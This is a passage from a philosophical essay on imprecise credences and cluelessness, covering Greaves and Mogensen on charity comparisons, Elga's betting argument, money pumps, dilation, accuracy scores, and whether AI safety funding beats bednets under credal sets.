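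This shows that she didn't value the offers equally, but her credences could still be precise. She might have a credence of exactly 0.43 that she can't identify by introspection. The bet would then be worth £4.30 to her, more than either certain sum, and she would be hesitating because she doesn't know what her credence is. Levi distinguishes beliefs that are exact but hard to introspect from beliefs that have no exact value. Insensitivity to sweetening is consistent with both, so the case for imprecise credences still depends on Joyce's point about evidence.

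### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves asks what thin evidence means for people who want their actions to have good consequences. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. They delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, which affects who meets whom and which children are conceived later that day. Those children will do things that other children would not have done, and the effects will continue for centuries.

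Greaves argues that such effects neither fade with time nor cancel out. The number of people whose existence depends on the act is likely to grow from one generation to the next. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. Ten thousand effects would typically produce a net gain or loss on the order of 100 units, enough to outweigh the value of one safe crossing. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will make the world better in the end.

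She can still compare expected values despite this kind of ignorance. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is another in which *not* helping does, and the two deserve equal credence. They therefore cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because of its visible benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls cases like this "simple" cluelessness.

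The reasoning treats matching possibilities as equally likely, which caused trouble in the bookshelf example. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true. Statisticians who analyze medical trials typically start from probabilities that favor no answer, and a person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's conclusion from a test.

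In cases of "complex" cluelessness, a person has some reasons to expect that the unforeseeable effects of one option would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Saving children affects the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many children parents have. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the two dictator stories, these arguments aren't symmetric, so nothing justifies giving them equal credence. Greaves suggests that the right response may be a credal set in which one option is better according to some members and worse according to others.

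She offers this tentatively. People face the same structure when they choose a degree course, decide whether to have children or wonder whether to give up caffeine, and few of them feel paralyzed. She concludes that paralyzed donors may be overreacting, or that her account has missed what troubles them. She also doubts that maximality (which she calls the liberal criterion) can explain the discomfort. If every option is permitted, a donor can choose arbitrarily and without agonizing, as one would between two identical bales of hay.

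*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the choice to help the old lady is less well justified than it seems.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen combines complex cluelessness with maximality. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that a donor who wants to do the most good should choose the Against Malaria Foundation.

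Mogensen reaches a different conclusion about a donor who cares only about the impartial good, meaning the total good done, whoever receives it. His argument has four steps:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that the donor's beliefs should form a credal set, and on at least one member of that set Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
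3. The donor chooses by maximality.
4. So she need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. (She need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.)

The long-run effects dominate because the number of possible future lives is so large, as in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies about 10¹⁶ future lives. A change in extinction risk of one in 10¹⁶ would then be worth as much as the life of the child whom the bednets save.

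Mogensen finds conflicting evidence about the direction of the effects at every stage. Some studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller response. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. The extra lives might also be good in themselves. Less malaria may speed up economic growth, though the evidence is mixed, and nobody knows whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely.

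Suppose a donation that saves one child also changes the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵, in a direction the donor doesn't know, and that this change is worth ten lives either way. If *p* is her credence that the change is for the better, the donation's expected value is 1 + 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 9 lives. If *p* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from a loss of one life to a gain of three. If the wish counts as zero for simplicity, she has no preference between the donation and the wish, because the range includes both losses and gains. If the change in extinction risk were a thousand times smaller, the value of saving the child would outweigh it whatever *p* was, and she would prefer the donation.

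The calculation also shows that the donor's set can be narrow. It only has to include some value below 0.45 if the long-run effect is ten lives, or below 0.49995 if it is ten thousand. A set from 0.55 to 0.9 is wider than one from 0.4 to 0.6, but every member of it favors the bednets. Mogensen's result therefore requires evidence so balanced that the set includes both favorable and unfavorable odds. Even a modest reason to think that saving children helps in the long run would restore the usual ranking, provided every member of the set reflected it.

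Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set must be spread out in this way. One proposed rule is that credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Joyce's counterexample is a coin drawn from an urn in which every coin biased toward one side is matched by another equally biased toward the other. The coin could have any bias, yet the right credence for either side is exactly one half. No accepted rule has replaced the proposal, so Mogensen relies on intuition about how poor the evidence is. He thinks this intuition is strong enough that those who deny it should have to argue against it.

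### What follows for effective altruist priorities

Mogensen expects his result to extend to GiveWell's other leading charities in global health, because their long-run effects are just as obscure. He also doubts that maximality would require a donor to favor projects aimed directly at the far future, including efforts to raise awareness of the dangers of AI. He argues that we lack good evidence that such projects achieve their aims, so people have to rely on the kind of intuitive guesswork that has a poor record where it can be checked. He leaves the question to further study, and later writers have extended the argument to AI safety in detail.

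Mogensen concludes that we currently have no compelling decision theory that gives the long-term future as much weight as longtermists do, does not understate how deep our uncertainty is, and also supports the usual effective altruist priorities. He is still inclined to believe that those priorities are right.

He also doesn't claim that maximality is correct, only that people should avoid drawing conclusions that conflict with a rule they can't exclude. But by that standard, they should be equally cautious about conclusions that conflict with any other rule they can't exclude. At most, this supports suspending judgment about whether the donor must choose the bednets, which is a weaker conclusion than that she may choose either charity.

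The comparison between two charities also leaves out the donor's other options. If some third charity were better than Make-A-Wish on every member of her set, maximality would forbid Make-A-Wish, just as the Sure grant ruled out making no grant. E-admissibility would forbid it even if the better charity differed from one member to another. For example, on a member where bednets do harm by increasing the population, a good family planning charity would probably do better than Make-A-Wish, because it addresses population growth directly. Mogensen takes seriously the possibility that every member favors some such alternative, but doubts that the alternatives exist, since a family planning programme may fail or have harmful side effects of its own.

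### Is the conclusion absurd?

Many people think bednets are clearly a better use of money than Make-A-Wish, and they are much less sure that all of Mogensen's premises are true. They can accept that his reasoning is valid, reject his conclusion, and infer that at least one premise is false.

It seems even worse that maximality does not require the donor to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to an imaginary charity with exactly the opposite effects, direct and indirect. In the calculation above, the opposite charity's expected value runs from a loss of three lives to a gain of one. The Against Malaria Foundation's expected value is six lives higher than its opposite's at one end of the donor's set and two lives lower at the other.

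A charity that spread malaria would not be the exact opposite of the Against Malaria Foundation. Deliberately infecting children would also destroy trust and encourage other cruelty, and those effects are not the reverse of anything the foundation does. A donor could be sure that such a charity was worse and still be unsure about the exact opposite. Most people also think it wrong to infect children whatever the long-run results, but Mogensen's argument is only about a donor whose sole concern is the total good.

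Someone who rejects the argument's conclusion must still decide which premise to give up. They could reject imprecise credences altogether, or keep them and insist that the bednets come out ahead on every reasonable member of the set. Alternatively, maximality may give too much influence to members with little support. If membership came in degrees, as Mogensen suggests it might, a rule could give the marginal members less influence, but it is hard to do this without bringing back the exact weights that a credal set is meant to avoid.

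Mogensen himself has some sympathy for the objection. He compares his position to that of a philosopher who can't answer a skeptical argument but still doesn't believe its conclusion. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a short critique from 2024, criticizes him for giving no reason to keep believing the usual priorities after arguing that such beliefs understate our uncertainty. It adds that he understates the uncertainty too, by leaving out what other civilizations might do with the universe if humanity did not survive, and important considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

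A more direct answer is that intuition can't judge total consequences. Mogensen agrees that people can see that saving a child's life is better than granting a wish, if everything else is equal. But nobody has ever observed the total effects of a donation over thousands of years, so nobody has been able to learn which totals are good. He retells a priest's story about a boy who pulled another child out of the Danube. The rescuer said the child was Adolf Hitler. Anyone who watched the rescue would have been right to admire it, but could not have judged its total consequences from that admiration.

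This answer works against someone who claims simply to *see* that the bednets have better total consequences, but less well against someone who infers it, for example from a belief that healthier societies tend to be more stable and better at dealing with global dangers. The second person is making an empirical claim about which option the evidence favors, and it has to be assessed on its merits. The answer also doesn't show that the evidence is as balanced as Mogensen supposes. His own case for that rests on an intuition about how much the evidence supports, though people have more practice judging this than the total value of history.

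People can better judge choices about their own lives, where they can often see how things turn out. Imprecise credences and maximality don't allow a person who wants a long and healthy life to walk into traffic, because no reasonable probability function makes the remote benefits of being hit by a car outweigh the injuries. If they did allow it, that would be a good reason to reject one or the other. They may well allow her either to have children or not to, but many people already think either choice can be reasonable.

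Public policy is a harder case. Greaves's examples of complex cluelessness include going to war and raising taxes to pay for schools. If the far-future effects of such decisions are as important and as hard to weigh as those of bednets, then under maximality, a government that cared only about total consequences could decide most of them either way. We can't judge the total effects of a war by intuition any better than those of a bednet. But a government needs some basis for choosing, and if total consequences don't provide one, it has to use something else, such as the effects it can foresee or the rights of the people involved.

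## The case for acting on a single best guess

Someone who finds these results unacceptable can choose one probability for each uncertain claim and maximize expected value. She doesn't have to believe that her evidence singles out that number. Elga, who defends precise credences, allows that two rational people with the same evidence may hold different ones, as long as each is exact. His view could be right even if Joyce is correct that thin evidence does not favor 0.4 over 0.7. But Elga then has to show that declining to pick a number is a mistake for some other reason.

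### Elga's two bets

Suppose a woman cares only about money, and her credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers her two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't. She knows from the start that both offers are coming and that she will learn nothing about the weather in between. If *p* is the probability of rain, her four possible courses of action have these expected values:

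| Course of action | Expected value | Range across her set |
|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | $5 | $5 |
| Take only Bet A | 15 − 25p | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Take only Bet B | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Refuse both bets | $0 | $0 |

Taking both bets wins $5 whatever the weather, so it makes no sense to refuse both. A person with a precise credence *p* will never do so, because Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6, Bet B is worth taking if *p* is above 0.4, and every value of *p* meets at least one of these conditions. She may still refuse one bet. If *p* is 0.8, for instance, Bet B alone has an expected value of $10, which is better than a certain $5.

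The woman with the imprecise credence has no preference between taking and refusing Bet A, or between taking and refusing Bet B, because the expected value of each bet may be positive or negative. If she applies maximality to each offer separately, she may refuse both and pass up a guaranteed $5.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The bettor could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, and Elga asks why evidence too thin for an exact credence should support an exact price. Or refusing Bet A could narrow her range to 0.6 to 0.8, which would commit her to taking Bet B. But her choice is not evidence about the weather, and by the same reasoning a person who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain.

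A more natural suggestion is that she should plan ahead and refuse Bet A only if she intends to take Bet B. Elga replies by imagining two women with the same beliefs, one who has refused Bet A and now faces Bet B, and another who was only ever offered Bet B. Both have the same money at stake and care about nothing else, so he argues that if the second may refuse Bet B, the first may too. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

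Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga assumes too much about sequences of choices, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable ones. The table supports them. If the woman applies maximality to whole courses of action, she prefers taking both bets to refusing both, because it is $5 better on every member of her set. She may then take both, only A or only B. Keeping to her plan does not require her to choose anything she considers worse. Once she has refused Bet A, she has no preference between taking and refusing Bet B, so the plan only settles a choice that her beliefs left open. She has a reason to keep to it, since she would otherwise miss a certain gain, whereas a rule about mirrors has no such reason. However, she has to let her past affect what she does now, which a person with precise credences never needs to do.

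In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) offers another way out by treating imprecision as a kind of vagueness. On a common account of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every way of making the vague matter exact. Whatever exact credence the woman might have, she ought to take at least one of the bets. So it is definitely true that she ought to take at least one, though there may be no fact about which.

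Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the worst-case rule also avoids the problem. Someone who follows the rule and thinks ahead can work out her second choice first. If she has taken Bet A, refusing Bet B leaves her with a worst case of −$5, while taking it guarantees $5, so she would take it. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B on its own has a worst case of −$7.50, so she would refuse it. Her first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, and she takes Bet A. The rule's dependence on what the chooser already holds looks like a defect in other cases, but here it protects her by leading her to accept Bet B once she holds Bet A.

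Elga originally concluded that credences must be precise because no acceptable rule for choosing goes with imprecise ones. Once he grants that one rule passes his test, the bets alone no longer count against imprecise credences, though they still count against applying maximality or E-admissibility to one choice at a time. The argument remains influential. Vasco Grilo, who shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, said that because he agrees with it, he isn't worried by arguments that altruists can't justify preferring any action to another.

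### Paying to keep what one already has

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone, through her own preferences, to pay for something she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs one for people with incomplete preferences, meaning people who find some options incomparable. It applies more broadly than Elga's argument because it covers preferences that are incomplete due to either imprecise credences or values that are hard to compare.

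Suppose a funder finds a research grant and a policy grant incomparable, and a fee of a dollar or two isn't enough to give her a preference. She plans to make the research grant. If she switches to the policy grant and then pays $1 to switch back, neither switch goes against her preferences, but she ends up with her original plan and one dollar less. She wouldn't necessarily lose money, because she could stop after the first switch.

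Gustafsson argues that one of the two trades must still be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then she can no longer get the free research grant and has no preference between the remaining options. He concludes that the first trade is irrational and, more generally, that it is irrational for someone to turn down an offer if doing so might leave them with something worse than the offer and can't lead to anything they prefer to it.

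With this principle, he can build a pump that forces her to pay. She receives up to four offers, and accepting any of the first three ends the series:

1. The research grant with a $1 fee.
2. The research grant with a $2 fee.
3. The policy grant with no fee.
4. A choice between the research grant with no fee and the policy grant with a $1 fee.

She reasons backward from the fourth offer, where she might choose either option because she has no preference between them. Refusing the third offer could leave her with the policy grant and a fee, which is worse than the free policy grant she gets by accepting, and can't get her anything she prefers to it. So she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the research grant with a $2 fee and the free policy grant, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could leave her paying $2 for the research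 grant instead of $1, and can't get her anything she prefers. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1, although she could have had the research grant for free by refusing three times.

Gustafsson says that with more rounds, the same method can make the loss ruinous. He also answers the worry that nobody could rank every pair of options in advance. Complete preferences require only the ability to rank options when they come up, just as a calculator can produce any sum on request without storing them all.

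The argument needs about ten assumptions, and its critics focus on one he calls decision-tree separability, which is that a choice should depend only on the options still available, not on those the chooser has passed up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, drops this assumption. Petersen proposes that, among the plans an agent finds acceptable now, it avoid any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. At the fourth offer, the funder would remember that she had turned down the policy grant without a fee, so she would not accept it with one and would choose the research grant instead. Because she can foresee this, she can safely refuse the earlier offers.

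Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain, under several standard ways of planning ahead. The rule never requires them to choose something they like less, because it only chooses among options that their preferences leave open. He also argues that an agent that knows what choices lie ahead can keep using the rule without ending up acting as though its preferences were complete. If the agent doesn't know, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps in its preferences can close.

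The proofs assume precise beliefs, so they don't directly cover a funder with a credal set, though looking at whole plans gave the same protection in Elga's case. Gustafsson would say that the options she has already turned down are a sunk cost. That objection is strong when remembering past choices leads someone to choose what she now likes less, as when a person sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. It is weaker when she prefers neither option and uses her memory to avoid wasting money. A defender of complete preferences can still point out that someone who has them gets the same protection without having to remember anything.

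None of this applies to a funder who uses a credal set with the worst-case rule or the Hurwicz rule. Both rules score every option, so her preferences have no gaps. But the rules violate other axioms of expected utility theory, and one result is that she may sometimes want to avoid learning something.

### Learning that widens the set

New information can make an imprecise credence less precise, which philosophers call dilation. A version of Roger White's 2010 example begins with the funder whose credence that a programme works runs from 0.4 to 0.7. A colleague who knows whether it works takes a fair coin and writes the true word, "works" or "fails", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that only the words show, and the funder tosses it.

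Before she looks, her credence that the coin landed heads is exactly 0.5. If she sees the word "works", the coin is heads up if and only if the programme works, so her credence in heads becomes 0.4 to 0.7. If she sees "fails", the coin is heads up if and only if the programme fails, so her credence in heads becomes 0.3 to 0.6. She therefore knows before looking that her precise credence will become imprecise, whatever she sees.

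Each member of her set updates normally, though the overall result seems perverse to defenders of precise credences. The member that gives the programme a 0.7 chance of working moves from 0.5 to 0.7 if she sees "works" and to 0.3 if she sees "fails". Those outcomes are equally likely, so its average credence afterwards is still 0.5. A person with a precise credence of 0.7 would update in the same way. The funder has learned that two claims are either both true or both false, so her doubt about one now extends to the other. Someone who already accepts that her credence about the programme should be imprecise has little reason to object.

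The effect on choices is more troubling. Suppose she can bet on the coin, winning $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. If she bets without looking, the bet's expected value is $1 on every member of her set. If she looks first, its worst expected value is −$1.20 after "works" and −$3.40 after "fails". Under the worst-case rule she would refuse it in both cases and get nothing, so she would pay up to $1 not to look at the coin. Elga notes in his errata that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information, and credits the point to 2004 work by Seidenfeld.

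A person with precise credences who maximizes expected value never has to avoid free information. If looking has no side effects, it can't lower her expected value, because she could always ignore what she learns and act as she would have anyway. Looking may also raise her expected value. With a credence of 0.55 that the programme works, she would bet after seeing "works", when the bet is worth $2.10, and decline after seeing "fails", when it is worth −$0.10. She gets $1.05 on average, five cents more than she would without looking.

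Maximality does not force the funder to pay to avoid looking. After looking, she has no preference between betting and declining, so she may bet whatever she finds. If she decides beforehand to do so, looking leaves her no worse off. But if she expects to choose arbitrarily after looking, she may decline a bet she considered good before looking. As with Elga's bets, she needs to choose a whole plan and keep to it. The charge that imprecise agents pay to avoid free information is therefore serious against the worst-case rule but weaker against maximality, and it is not a general objection to credal sets.

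### Taking the sugar

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a related problem in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Someone can't compare two prizes, and a fair coin decides which goes in the left box and which in the right. Hare then adds a dollar to the left box. She now has a reason to take that box, because it gives her the same chance of each prize as the other box, plus a dollar. But if she could see which prize was in each box, she would lose that reason, because adding a dollar to one prize isn't enough to make it better than the other.

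The same thing can happen with imprecise credences. Suppose the prizes are the stranger's two offers that the woman could not compare: £4 for certain and a ticket for the £10 bet on toothpaste. The left box also contains an extra 10 pence. Before she opens the boxes, the left one is worth 10 pence more on every member of her set, so maximality requires her to take it. After she opens them, she will have no preference, because 10 pence is too little to settle the comparison between the two offers.

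Two appealing principles conflict here: that she should take the better prospect, and that she should not act on a preference she knows she would lose if she were better informed. They never conflict in this way for a person with precise credences who maximizes expected value. If such a person prefers the left box now, there must be something she could find inside that would leave her still preferring it. Defenders of precise credences can count this in their favor.

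Hare thinks she should take the sugar, meaning the box with the extra money. That seems right, and maximality gives the same answer. Her better-informed self would not prefer the other box, so she has no opposing judgment to defer to. If she knew that she would prefer the left box whatever she found inside, maximality would require her to prefer it now, because each member of her set would rank it higher on average. Maximality therefore matches the preferences she knows she would have, but it can also require a preference when she knows she would have none.

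In *Share the Sugar* (2025), Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears extend the problem to groups. They show that, given some plausible background assumptions, incomparable values create a conflict between two modest principles. One is that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The other is that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Because the argument is against incomparable outcomes, it doesn't apply to a funder who thinks all possible futures are comparable in value but can't compare her options because she doesn't know how likely those futures are. It would apply to her only if someone restated it for probabilities.

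Deference is also at issue in a recent dispute about altruism. Anthony DiGiovanni, who thinks that altruists should often suspend judgment, holds that a person can justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if she in some sense expects an idealized version of herself to assign the preferred action a higher expected value. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that this condition concerns a better-informed evaluator's verdict, which people can sometimes infer indirectly. A patient may have good reason to think that a specialist would recommend surgery without being able to compare the treatments herself. But she would need some evidence of what specialists recommend, and nobody has yet observed an ideal evaluator's judgments about the far future.

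### Accuracy

A defender of imprecise credences can always reply to arguments about bets and trades that the chooser should keep her beliefs and change her decision rule. The argument from accuracy doesn't involve choices, so it counts against the credal set itself.

The Brier score is a common measure of inaccuracy. It is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. A person with a precise credence always expects it to score better than any other number would, so the measure never gives her an incentive to change it without evidence.

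Now suppose that someone wants to score an imprecise credence running from 0.4 to 0.7, and that it gets 0.25 if the claim is true. A precise credence of 0.5 also gets 0.25 if the claim is true, and the same if it is false. There are two possibilities for the score that the imprecise credence gets if the claim is false:

- It is 0.25 or more. The precise credence of 0.5 is then at least as accurate as the imprecise one whatever the truth turns out to be, so accuracy gives no reason to be imprecise.
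- It is less than 0.25, say 0.2. Then a person whose credence is 0.5 expects a score of 0.225 from the imprecise credence and 0.25 from her own. Someone who has tossed a fair coin thousands of times would expect to become more accurate by giving up her well-supported 0.5, which is absurd.

The dilemma doesn't depend on the starting figure of 0.25. Whatever score between 0 and 1 the imprecise credence gets if the claim is true, some precise credence gets the same score. In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved more generally that no score consisting of a single real number gives every forecaster, precise or imprecise, a strict incentive to report her actual credence. In 2017, Miriam Schoenfield argued that people who care only about accuracy can't be required to have imprecise credences and that even permitting them is hard to justify.

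One reply is that a single number is the wrong way to measure the accuracy of a set. Someone who thinks some options are incomparable may well think the same of some states of belief. Seidenfeld and his colleagues also show that a two-part score, with the second part breaking ties in the first, does give the right incentives to forecasters who follow the worst-case rule. Another reply, which Schoenfield leaves open, is that rational people must respect their evidence as well as pursue accuracy, and respecting thin evidence may mean not having an exact credence.

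The argument is also of limited use to a funder, because it doesn't identify which precise credence she should have. It implies only that some precise credence would be at least as accurate as her set. A higher credence is more accurate if the programme works, and a lower one is more accurate if it doesn't, so if her evidence can't help her choose between 0.45 and 0.55, considering accuracy won't help either. In the earlier example, her decision about the programme depends on which side of 0.5 she chooses.

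### Fragile credences

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that donors face a real problem but thinks they have misdescribed it. He argues that credences about the long-run effects of charity are fragile rather than imprecise. A donor can give a probability that economic growth in poor countries benefits the far future, but she should expect her answer to change if she thinks about it for another week.

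Lewis uses this idea to redraw Greaves's distinction. No amount of thought will reveal whether helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator, so there is no point in trying to find out. Questions about population or growth are also very hard, but people can make some progress on them. Since they matter far more than the exact number of children a bednet saves, he thinks donors should spend more of their time on them. Someone who is still very uncertain after thinking about them for a thousand years should act on her best guess, and so should someone who had only a few minutes. But a donor with plenty of time would be wrong to stop after a few minutes.

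His best guess is that the Against Malaria Foundation does more good overall than Make-A-Wish, mostly because communities with fewer child deaths tend to do better in ways that may help the long-term future. He isn't very confident, but he says that someone who cares about consequences should decide on the balance of probabilities rather than wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

One of his complaints about credal sets is that a single member can block a comparison that all the others support. He doubts that people are ever as neutral between the members as this implies. He might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7 and still find one of these more reasonable than the other. An honest description of his beliefs would include that impression, however rough, but a set without weights leaves it out.

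Lewis also argues that evidence can leave a set of credences almost unchanged. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and includes every possible prior in her set. One of these priors is equivalent to having already seen the coin land tails 10,000 times and heads once. After 100 heads in a row, it still gives heads a probability of only 101/10,101, or about 0.01. Other priors in the set shift even less, so her credence in heads still ranges from 0 to 1, and she never learns anything about the coin.

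She could leave such members out, because nothing in her evidence supports them. This works for the coin, but it is harder to apply to a question such as whether a larger population makes extinction more likely, where even years of research would produce only weak evidence. A member that hardly responds to weak evidence may be reasonable, and Lewis considers it ad hoc to exclude members because they are slow to change. He adds that people have only a vague idea of which functions belong in their sets, yet adding a single function can change the answer maximality gives. A person with a precise credence also has to make arbitrary choices, but her conclusions are usually less sensitive to one extreme possibility.

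The veto comes from maximality, and another decision rule could avoid it. The more important complaint is about belief, and it claims that people do have some sense of which probabilities are more plausible. If that is true of the far future, a set without weights misdescribes what people think. DiGiovanni answers that the weights face the same difficulty as the original credences. A person may have some reasons to give more weight to one probability function and other reasons to favor another, with no principled way to balance them.

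Carl Shulman, another defender of precise credences, argues that only an unusual set of credences produces a tie. In an example from an online discussion, a woman's credence that her work would speed up AI development runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Shulman notes that this range is centered exactly on 0.5. If she averaged over almost any other range of the same length, she would have a reason to act. He thinks that people who round off their credences throw away information and make worse decisions. Averaging would give the funder a credence of 0.55 and a reason to support the programme, but the two sides disagree about whether she may give every value in her range equal weight.

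### The argument that one must choose anyway

Many people are more persuaded by the simpler argument that a funder has to decide even if she suspends judgment. She will either fund the programme or not, and doing nothing is also a choice. Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, has argued that people can always ask themselves how they would bet. If they have to act, they may as well act on the answer. Lewis similarly says that if he were forced at gunpoint to give money to one of the two charities, he wouldn't flip a coin.

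The argument shows that people need a way to choose, but not that their choice has to express a belief about which option has better consequences. A woman who must marry one of two suitors, and who can't say which marriage would be happier, may choose the one she has already promised to marry. Her choice doesn't reveal a credence above 0.5 that this marriage would be happier. DiGiovanni makes the same distinction for altruists. If total consequences leave several options open, they can choose among them for other moral reasons, such as a duty not to cause harm. He also accepts that someone at gunpoint might name a number, but denies that it has to be what she believes when nobody is forcing her.

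Defenders of best guesses often add that acting on them leads to better decisions. Lewis says that he will do worse by withholding judgment if his guesses track the truth even slightly. DiGiovanni replies that this argument presupposes the standard it is meant to defend. When the funder acts on a credence of 0.55, she expects to do better than someone who stays undecided, but she uses the same 0.55 to calculate that. If she used 0.4, which is also in her set, she would expect funding the programme to do harm. To say that she will do better on average, someone has to weight the credences in her set, and she has found no way to justify any weights.

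The reply is sound against anyone who argues purely from expected value, but it does not apply to the claim that people's guesses have beaten chance. That track record is evidence from outside the funder's own credences, though it comes from questions with much shorter time horizons than those about the far future.

In 2026, Michael Dickens published an extended defense of best guesses that tries to avoid this circularity. He argues, among other things, that doubts about unforeseen consequences would undermine everyday decisions too. Someone who eats a sandwich can't rule out dangers she has never thought of, yet nobody thinks she should suspend judgment about eating it. DiGiovanni responds that she understands how sandwiches work and has eaten many without harm, but has neither kind of knowledge about the far future. Dickens replies that this sandwich is new too, so the difference is one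 of degree. He may be right, but a difference of degree can be enough. Under maximality, the doubt matters only if it is large enough to change the sign, and the doubt about the sandwich is too small to do that.

Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and nobody can fully explain how. A best guess about the future may similarly rest on more than the guesser can put into words. But forecasters of the far future have no record like the mathematicians' later proofs, which weakens the comparison. Without one, they can't tell whether their intuitions reflect hidden knowledge or only habit.

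In his most direct argument, Alice is about to put two piles of objects on a scale, and he can't see either pile. He can think of reasons why either might be heavier, and those reasons don't exactly cancel out. Even so, he thinks it reasonable to expect no tilt on average. If Alice then shows him a pebble from the left pile, he suspects that the left pile is heavier, since a randomly chosen object is more likely to come from the larger pile. So even someone who knows almost nothing can have a view, and a small piece of evidence can change it.

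One critic objected that the pebble isn't a fair test, because it is much better evidence than anything Dickens had before. A better test would be a faint breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If he would now bet on the dustier pile, he must have believed that his earlier reasons canceled out exactly, and he has not said why they should. Dickens can answer that they only need to cancel exactly in his expectation, not in fact. That assumption is as natural for two piles he knows almost nothing about as it was for Greaves's two dictator stories. It is much harder to defend in her complex cases, and slowing down AI looks like one of them.

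## The case that every reasonable set favours AI safety work

Someone can accept both credal sets and maximality and still hold that a funder should prefer AI safety work to bednets, if she believes that every probability function worth including gives AI safety work the higher expected value. Greaves and MacAskill defend a position of this kind. They don't say whether imprecise beliefs are ever required, or even permissible, but they think no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their argument about the far future.

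Their example is a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. They don't think any reasonable credal set contains such a function. They admit that this "does seem less clear" than the claim that nobody could reasonably adopt the function as a single precise credence. The caution is sensible, since people may include functions in their sets that they would never act on alone.

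### Why a very small benefit is hard to believe

Greaves and MacAskill have to reduce all their inputs at once to get an estimate as low as 0.001 lives per $100. They assume that the expected number of future people is 10¹⁴, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion of spending removes 0.001% of that risk. The spending then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁰, so $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying this by 10¹⁴ people gives 0.001 lives.

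If the expected number of future people were 10²⁴ instead, the other two inputs would still give ten million lives per $100. An expectation of only 10¹⁴ requires great confidence that the future will be small, because a credence of one in ten billion that 10²⁴ people will live is enough to add 10¹⁴ to the expected number. The credence function that Greaves and MacAskill reject therefore assigns near-certainty to the claims that the future is small, that AI is safe and that money would achieve almost nothing, and thin evidence is a poor basis for so much certainty. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the numbers are contentious and call for more research on them.

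Excluding such functions can still leave a very wide set. Suppose the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 10%, the share of it that $1 billion removes ranges from 0.01% to 10%, and the expected number of future lives ranges from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴. The expected benefit of spending $100 on AI safety work then ranges from one life to 10¹⁵ lives. Even the lowest figure is 40 times the benefit of spending the same amount on bednets, so maximality requires the funder to prefer AI safety work. A much narrower set, ranging from a loss of 0.1 lives to a gain of 0.1, would leave her without a preference.

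The benchmark of 0.025 lives leaves out the long-run effects of bednets. In the earlier example, saving a child changed the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵ in an unknown direction. At 0.025 lives per $100, the change per $100 is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, 40,000 times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety work. If those figures are roughly right, the long-run effects of bednets are too small to change the ranking. They would matter under the function that Greaves and MacAskill reject, where AI safety work changes the risk by only 10⁻¹⁷.

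### High stakes do not settle the sign

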